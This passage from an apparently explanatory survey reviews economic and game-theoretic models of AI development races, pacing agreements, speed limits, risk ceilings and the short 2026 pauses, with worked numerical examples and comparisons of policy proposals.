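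The last column of the table allows for secrecy. A firm's newest model may be invisible to its rival until release, which gives the firm time to build a lead that it keeps even if the rival then races. The longer models stay hidden, the more tempting it is to cheat. At a hazard of 3%, the temptation becomes too strong only if models stay hidden for nearly four years, far longer than any developer is known to have waited. When the hazard is close to the lower limit, four months is enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the hidden period. A rival would not have known about a system like the unreleased OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack.

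Pacing also has to start early enough. With a 3% hazard, two evenly matched firms already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.1 years. Otherwise, each prefers to keep racing and accept the danger. A slow start in safety research can therefore rule out a pause that would have worked a few years earlier.

Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain. Higher profits make it harder. If α − β were 0.4 instead of 0.04, joint pacing would need a hazard of 20% a year. The discount rate would also have to exceed 40% for the values to make sense. The revenue of leading AI companies has lately grown far faster than 4% a year, so the invented numbers in the table probably make pacing look easier than it is. But they may also make it look harder, because the firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg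 and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

Their model has no hidden threshold, because both firms always know exactly how far they are above the safety line. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that uncertainty about where the line is would make pacing harder.

### Why a worse disaster might not slow anyone down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In the model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. The winner takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe harms both players equally, whoever causes it.

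Suppose that deploying first is worth 30, coming second is worth 0, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the rival will deploy anyway, the payoffs are

first: 30 − 0.2 × D
second: 0 − 0.2 × D

The expected value of going first is 30 higher than that of coming second, whatever D is. If D is 1,000, the two values are −170 and −200, so a rational player deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and shows that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He also concludes that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because they do not change the prize for winning.

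The argument assumes that waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. If a player's restraint led its rival to take more care, and the chance fell to 15%, waiting would be worth −150 and would be better than deploying first. In this example restraint is the better choice whenever D is above 600, so a worse catastrophe now makes restraint more attractive. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can hold back if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas his are already racing and treat the rival's acceleration as given.

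His result is therefore correct for players who expect their rivals to race regardless, and Fudenberg and Koh's racing equilibrium rests on the same expectation. The two papers disagree about whether anything could change that expectation. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems the more reasonable one for two firms that can watch each other's progress, but less so for two governments that keep their projects secret.

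### How much faster do rivals go?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs going through a period of rapid progress, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule sets the same research effort for all three, chosen to maximise their combined value, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

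The labs go so much faster because they demand more from a delay. One more month gives safety research time to reduce the danger ahead, and an agreed rule accepts the month if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of accumulated hazard, the cost of waiting at Gan's discount rate. A lab in a race accepts it only if it removes at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start raises the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the labs' total value that goes to the winner. With three labs, a κ of 0.075 and a prize share of a half, this is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The first part is three times the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The second part comes from the contest for customers.

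Gan finds that the contest contributes more to the chance of catastrophe than the uncounted danger does. Removing only the contest cuts that chance from 75% to 12%, while removing only the uncounted danger cuts it to 33%. Removing either one has a large effect because the two multiply each other, so the contest's share of the gap between racing and the agreed rule depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, that share is about 65%.

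These results depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% are a forecasting group's judgements, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't show that labs race this hard, only how strong the pull of the market would have to be if they did. At the agreed pace, labs would spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research, which is close to a pause. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47%. If safety research taught the labs nothing during the extra months, they wouldn't slow down at all, either on their own or under an agreed rule, because delay would only prolong the exposure to existing models.

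More rivals make the race worse in most versions. Two labs take about 28 months and run a 53% risk, while four or five take under 15 months and run an 81% risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a certain market size, firms in the paper's model race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it stayed out, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

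Requiring every lab to do more safety work helps less than one might expect. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to about 54%, but the labs respond by moving all their remaining compute into the race.

In this model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would move the same frontier. Both reasons for racing would disappear, and the labs would settle at the agreed pace. This is the opposite of the worry about diffusion, which concerns what people do with an ability once they have it. Gan accepts that real releases fall short of his ideal, since they come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. With a lag of nine or ten months, labs still have a large head start to compete for, and everyone still gets the ability in the end.

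### What people do in a laboratory race

In these models, firms calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simplified race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last.

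Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Looking further, the researchers found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so, and that players who began with Unsafe tended to keep choosing it.

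The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further ahead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. These findings came from searching the data after the predictions had failed, so they need a new experiment to confirm them.

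The risk in this game was also private, since a reckless player endangered only their own winnings. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about shared catastrophes, where Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh. It does suggest that people match their rival's last move, so both racing and restraint would spread from one rival to another.

### Does rivalry always defeat restraint?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic dropped the pledge because of its rivals, which looks like good evidence that competition always overrides promises to hold back.

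Gan's model predicts that a voluntary pledge to keep to an agreed pace will fail, because every lab gains by speeding up from that pace. One lab slowing down doesn't necessarily slow the others either. In his baseline, rivals don't respond at all if one lab slows down a little.

Whether the new condition makes sense depends on how the risks combine. If all systems face one threshold, a developer without a lead doesn't move the frontier by pausing, so it gives up a lot and protects nobody. If each system has its own threshold, a developer that continues without adequate safeguards adds its own risk regardless of who leads. In the example with five developers, the total risk falls from 23% to 19% if one of them stops, even if that developer is in last place.

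If several developers adopt the condition, none of them pauses in a close race because none has a significant lead, even though all of them might prefer to slow down together. Since leads last about seven weeks, this would normally be the case.

But the change is weak evidence about restraint in general, because the company could rewrite its own policy, which gave rivals reason to doubt the original pledge. The more hopeful models rely on credible pledges. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, for example, find that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to go slower. Most of the Magdeburg students also broke their pledges when they gained by doing so, yet eight groups in ten avoided the catastrophe when the threshold was known and keeping the pledge was in each player's interest.

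Anthropic's pledge was also unconditional. In the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back only as long as the other does and races forever once it sees the other speed up, so a rival loses something by speeding up. A firm that promises to pause whatever its rivals do gives them no such reason to hold back, and may make racing more attractive to them. The events of February 2026 show that one developer would not keep such a promise alone, but not whether several developers could keep a conditional one.

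Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI development, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, but they could work as conditional promises only if each company could see how fast the others were developing AI.

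## Which rules from threshold models still hold for AI?

Economists draw four main pieces of advice from threshold models: stop at a chosen level and stay there, treat a level that has proved safe as safe from then on, slow down after a rapid rise, and gather information before going further. The first two come from the basic model, and the third comes from models in which crossing the threshold can go unnoticed. Gathering information applies to AI because developers can test their models.

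With AI, the dangerous level can move, a crossing can go unnoticed, tests can miss dangerous models, and several developers advance the frontier at once. The table shows how well each piece of advice holds under these conditions.

| Advice | If the dangerous level moves | If a crossing goes unseen | If tests are imperfect | If there are many developers | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a chosen level and stay | Fails if the level falls, too strict if it rises | The stop may come too late | The stop needs a safety margin | Works only if the leaders stop together | A temporary stop with a review date |
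| Treat a proven level as safe | Proof goes out of date | Proof takes months or years | A pass lowers the risk but doesn't remove it | One system's record is weak evidence about another | A certificate for one system, with an expiry date |
| Slow down after a rapid rise | Holds if defences are improving | Holds, and matters most here | Holds, because it leaves time to test | Rivals may not slow down | Sound, but nobody knows for how long |
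| Buy information before advancing | Holds, but the information ages | Holds, because tests are faster than waiting | Holds unless developers trust the test too much | Holds, but each developer buys too little | Sound, if someone makes developers do it |

### What is left of the advice

A permanent stop at a fixed level is the wrong plan if the threshold moves. In the earlier example, the planner should stop at 55 if the threshold is fixed. If the threshold falls by 2 units a month, so does the stopping point, and a planner who reviews the decision every six months would have to stop at 43 to avoid being above it by the first review. If better defences instead raise the threshold by 2 units a month, a planner who stays at 55 for six months gives up 12 units of gain without lowering the risk.

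A safe record can still justify keeping a model in use, but only for a limited time. The model that passed the better test had a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, and each year new tools had a 10% chance of making a safe model dangerous. Ignoring any evidence from the lack of incidents, the chance that the model is dangerous rises above 21%, the point at which the developer should hold it back, after about 21 months. The developer should test it again before then, even if nothing has gone wrong.

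Slowing down after a rapid rise is the rule that holds up best, because harm from AI also takes time to appear. It is less clear how long the slowdown should last. After the jump from 40 to 58, the chance that the developer had already crossed the threshold was 30%. If a crossing brings a 10% chance of catastrophe each month, that chance falls to 15% after about eight months without a catastrophe. If a crossing brings a 1% chance each month, the same fall takes more than seven years.

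The advice to gather more information also holds for AI, but competing developers have little reason to follow it. For a planner who would lose 45 in a catastrophe, the better test raised the average value of releasing the model from 0.6 to 6.8, a gain of about 6.2 units. A developer that keeps the whole gain of 12 but bears only 9 of the 45 gets 7.8 on average without the test and 8.3 with it. The test is worth only half a unit to that developer, which would skip it if the delay to the release would lose it more than that. This difference is a strong argument for compulsory testing.

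Choosing a stopping point or the size of a safety margin still requires a probability distribution for the dangerous level, and nobody has good grounds for choosing one. Some economists have looked for rules that don't need one.

### Limiting speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who oversees one firm as it scales up a new technology. The regulator and the firm can each learn about the dangers in two ways. Learning by doing means scaling up and seeing what happens, which is risky because scaling up is irreversible in the model. Learning by waiting means holding the scale fixed while evidence accumulates, which delays the benefits.

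Suppose a technology is 80% likely to be good and will last ten years. At its full scale of 10 units, it brings society a benefit of 10 a year if it is good and a harm of 30 a year if it is bad. Waiting a year would show which it is. A trial at 2 units would show this immediately, but those 2 units could not be removed afterwards.

| Choice | Average value to society | Average value to a firm that bears a third of the harm |
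|---|---|---|
| Scale up fully now | 20 | 60 |
| Run a trial at 2 units | 68 | 76 |
| Wait a year | 72 | 72 |

Society should wait, but the firm would rather run the trial. If a trial at 1 unit were enough to give the answer, it would be worth 74 to society, more than waiting. So neither waiting nor running a trial is always the better way to learn.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how it would scale the technology if it were in direct control, using only its own information. The firm may scale it more slowly than that, but not faster. The limit at each date depends on what the regulator has learned by then. In the example, the limit is zero for the first year and then 10 if the news is good.

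Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever extra information the firm has, and however little of the harm it bears, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had run the technology itself. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, the outcome is exactly the regulator's plan. If it goes slower, society would share its reason for doing so, because the firm cares less about harm than society does. A tax could also slow the firm, but the right tax depends on what the firm knows and how much harm it bears, which the regulator can't see. When the technology has a finite number of possible scales, they also show that this is the only rule that both gives the same guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

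The guarantee covers the firm's knowledge and motives, but not the technology. The regulator still has to start with an estimate of the probability that the technology is bad. If that probability were 5% instead of 20% in the example, full scaling would be worth 80 and waiting would be worth 85.5. The case for waiting would then be much weaker.

Several of their assumptions matter for AI:

- The technology is either good at every scale or bad at every scale. An AI capability that was harmless up to 55 and catastrophic beyond it would not fit.
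- Nobody can reverse an increase in scale. This describes the capability frontier well, but a developer can withdraw a model from use.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. That is usually reasonable for AI, though Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did.
- The regulator can see the scale and enforce the limit.

The model also assumes only one firm. Adding rivals under the same limit would do little damage to the guarantee. They might all go ahead at the limit despite private bad news, but that is the outcome the regulator had planned. A rival in another country, outside the regulator's reach, would be a more serious problem.

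Koh and Sanguanmoo say their result also holds if a bad technology can become good over time as people build safeguards, provided this doesn't happen faster at larger scales. That version is closer to the usual argument for slowing AI down, that safety work needs time to catch up.

### Spreading a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply learning by waiting to the use of a technology. Their model economy has many sectors, such as education and finance, and each can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back.

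In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will eventually happen, and if it does, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

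A more promising technology should therefore spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. They assume that damage rises in proportion to a technology's productivity, so a faster-growing technology does more damage when people misuse it. And when the future benefits are very large, a delay of a few years matters relatively little. The result also requires the damage in a disaster to exceed the benefits.

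Without regulation, firms adopt the technology too early because they count only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on this outcome by temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

They assume that society learns at the same rate whether one sector or every sector uses the technology. If people discover the harms mainly through use, slow adoption would also slow learning, and a few early trials could be worth the risk. They leave that case to later work. The advice also concerns how widely people use AI, which governments can limit and partly reverse, rather than how capable the best model is.

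### Putting a ceiling on the hazard

Gan does without a threshold in his paper on risk ceilings. In his model the danger rises with capability, and safety research lowers it:

hazard per month = unprotected hazard × e^(−S)

The unprotected hazard is the danger that a given model and pace of development would pose if nobody had done any safety research. It includes state risk and step risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which the lab builds with compute it could otherwise use to improve its models or serve customers.

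A regulator makes two promises. The hazard will never exceed a ceiling, and no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about that long to catch up. In Gan's scenario, whether anyone can keep both promises depends on a short calculation:

1. Without safety knowledge, merely having the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes a catastrophe 94% likely within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of 4.8%. The hazard is therefore 57 times the ceiling.
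2. Cutting it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The whole job takes at least 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.
5. The job fits only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, as productive as Gan assumes.

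Even at 0.57, the lab would spend all 30 months on safety and have no compute left for development. Gan therefore looks for a plan that allows both. In this plan, the lab spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original schedule a year late. By then the original schedule takes only an eighth of the lab's compute, and the rest goes to more safety research.

| Productivity compared with Gan's assumption | Least time needed for safety research | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
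|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 months | Yes |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes, just, with this plan |
| 0.6 | 29 months | Unknown |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, against 75% for full-speed development at the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two years, because they get no service until month 30. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, a plan with 7.5 months of safety research also leaves a risk of 8%, and customers lose only 4.1% over five years.

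Every important input is a judgement, and most come from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offers the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. It also guesses that careful regulation could lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to produce it. If the same pause lowered the risk only to 60%, research would be less than half as productive, and no rule could keep both promises at this ceiling.

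Gan notes that some surveys of AI researchers give a risk of 5% to 10% instead of 75%. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change how productive safety research must be, because he sets the ceiling relative to the full-speed danger, so both fall together. The results depend much more on whether early safety research still works on later models. If half the knowledge goes out of date as capability rises, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

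The ceiling alone also gives weak protection. A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than in the race. The plan's chance is 8% because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on the total hazard over the period would protect people more directly.

Gan also compares the ceiling with rules that fix how a lab divides its compute. A ceiling makes the risk predictable but leaves the delay uncertain, while fixed shares do the reverse. The ceiling delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A lab with fixed shares would finish on the same date however productive safety research was, but if that research achieved nothing, one fixed-share rule would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would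 spend longer with dangerous models.

This approach replaces an unknown threshold with an unknown productivity. That is some improvement, because researchers can study whether a safety technique works, and whether it still works on the next model, without risking a catastrophe. But they would still have to estimate from those results how much the technique lowers the chance of catastrophe.

### How long can rivals hold a pause?

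A planner in the basic model can stay at a safe level indefinitely. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that two rival countries that agree to pause may find the pause harder to maintain over time. Their compute keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumes development can overtake the other sooner. In one example, a follower six months behind at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It needs only 8.6 months after a one-year joint pause, and 5.7 months after two years.

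The leader can respond only if it discovers the cheating within that time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race. A country that is caught cheating in time ends up in a race. If the probability of being caught is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, so a country does better by keeping the agreement when p is above about 32%.

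Inspectors need a higher monthly detection rate to keep a 32% chance of finding cheating when they have less time. At the start, they need a rate of about 3.2% a month. When the follower can catch up in 6.9 months, they need 5.6% a month, and the cost of monitoring cancels out each country's gain from the agreement. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also do the same safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, it can last 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't work at all.

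Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says no evidence guides the most important ones. Deterrence in this sense is also modest, since a cheat still has a 68% chance of success at the start. The example assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, although in Gan's scenario the original leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule.

The mechanism is more useful than the dates. The time to respond shrinks mainly because compute grows during the pause, so an agreement that also stopped compute growth would remove the main cause. The AI Futures Project proposes a five-year international pause, much longer than any of Gan's limits. Such a pause would need better monitoring, slower compute growth or both.

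### Does anyone model AI with a fixed hidden threshold?

None of the economic models of AI described here has a planner who raises capability towards a fixed threshold whose location is unknown. The models of Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo, and of Acemoglu and Lensman, have no fixed threshold. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know where the threshold is, and Perrier's model has no planner.

Other researchers may have applied the basic model to AI directly. Those who left it out did so because each wanted to study safety research, a regulator who knows less than the firm, or a rival, none of which fits in a model with a fixed hidden threshold.

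### The pacing proposals of 2026

Proposals to slow AI became common in 2026. In July, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a US think tank. The AI Futures Project then suggested four ways to pace this research within the United States. Each resembles one of the rules economists have studied.

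| Option | Closest economic rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements and use all compute to serve customers | Stop and stay | Existing models stay in use while the lab does little safety research |
| Reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | A speed limit | Auditors may struggle to classify how companies use compute |
| Do AI research only with models that are at least nine months old | Learning by waiting | Auditors have to recognise when a model is helping with AI research |
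| Limit the existential risk each company creates, for example to 1% a month | A risk ceiling | Assessors have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure |

Compulsory publication is meant to solve the problem in the second row, that regulators can't easily tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. A company that had to publish its results would gain little from passing off capabilities research as safety research, since its competitors would benefit too.

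The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best of the four options if governments implement it well, but recommends starting with the simpler ones. It notes that even a 1% limit would allow far more risk than other industries accept. US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

The group also wants most of the slowing to happen late, once AI models are capable enough to help with safety research. But in Gan's main scenario, a pause works best at the start. A 12-month pause then, with the freed compute going to safety research, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Near the end, such a pause adds risk, because the lab already has a dangerous model and little development remains to benefit from the research. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, however, the best time to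 start moves to the tenth month. The disagreement is about how quickly capable models improve safety research, which nobody has measured.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same sort of access as employees, and companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace. Governments would then seek a global agreement. The evaluators are the most relevant part of the plan to the economic models, because they could check whether a company was keeping to a speed limit.

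Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, one year of it at the usual level removes 64% of the later hazard and two years remove 87%. If it is only a tenth as productive, the figures are 10% and 19%. Gan chose his productivity to match a hopeful guess about regulation, so we can't use his figures to determine whether Amodei is right.

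Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is more pessimistic. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far more than the US lead over China allows. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down. He was responding to Amodei's second essay, from November, which called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that he believes people can build it safely. The essay also proposes five elements for AI legislation, which Amodei presents as a minimum, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

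Companies and governments disagree about who should set the pace of AI development. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments should decide, rather than any one company. But *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary from September, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Gan's clock is a reason to do this before a pause begins, because the time available to detect cheating shrinks afterwards.

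### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

The actual pauses were much shorter than any of the proposed ones. OpenAI stopped training its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and the model went on sale in September.

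OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run while it built new safeguards. The Indian Express reported on September 12 that the run was still paused, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives August 28 as the restart date. Anthropic's 18-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June stopped people from using the model but did not stop the company from training models.

A two-week delay is too short for learning by surviving. In the example of the jump from 40 to 58, surviving two weeks would lower the chance that the developer had already crossed the threshold by one percentage point, from 30% to 29%. At the productivity Gan assumes, two weeks of ordinary safety research would remove about 4% of the later hazard. At the recent pace on Epoch AI's index, a two-week delay corresponds to about half a point of progress, which is less than the margin of error of a single score.

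A pause of that length can still be worthwhile if a developer has a specific fault to fix, such as a gap in its monitoring, and keeps the model out of use until the fault is fixed. The benefit then depends on the repair, so the developer should resume when the repair works, however long that takes. A pause with a fixed end date could end before then.
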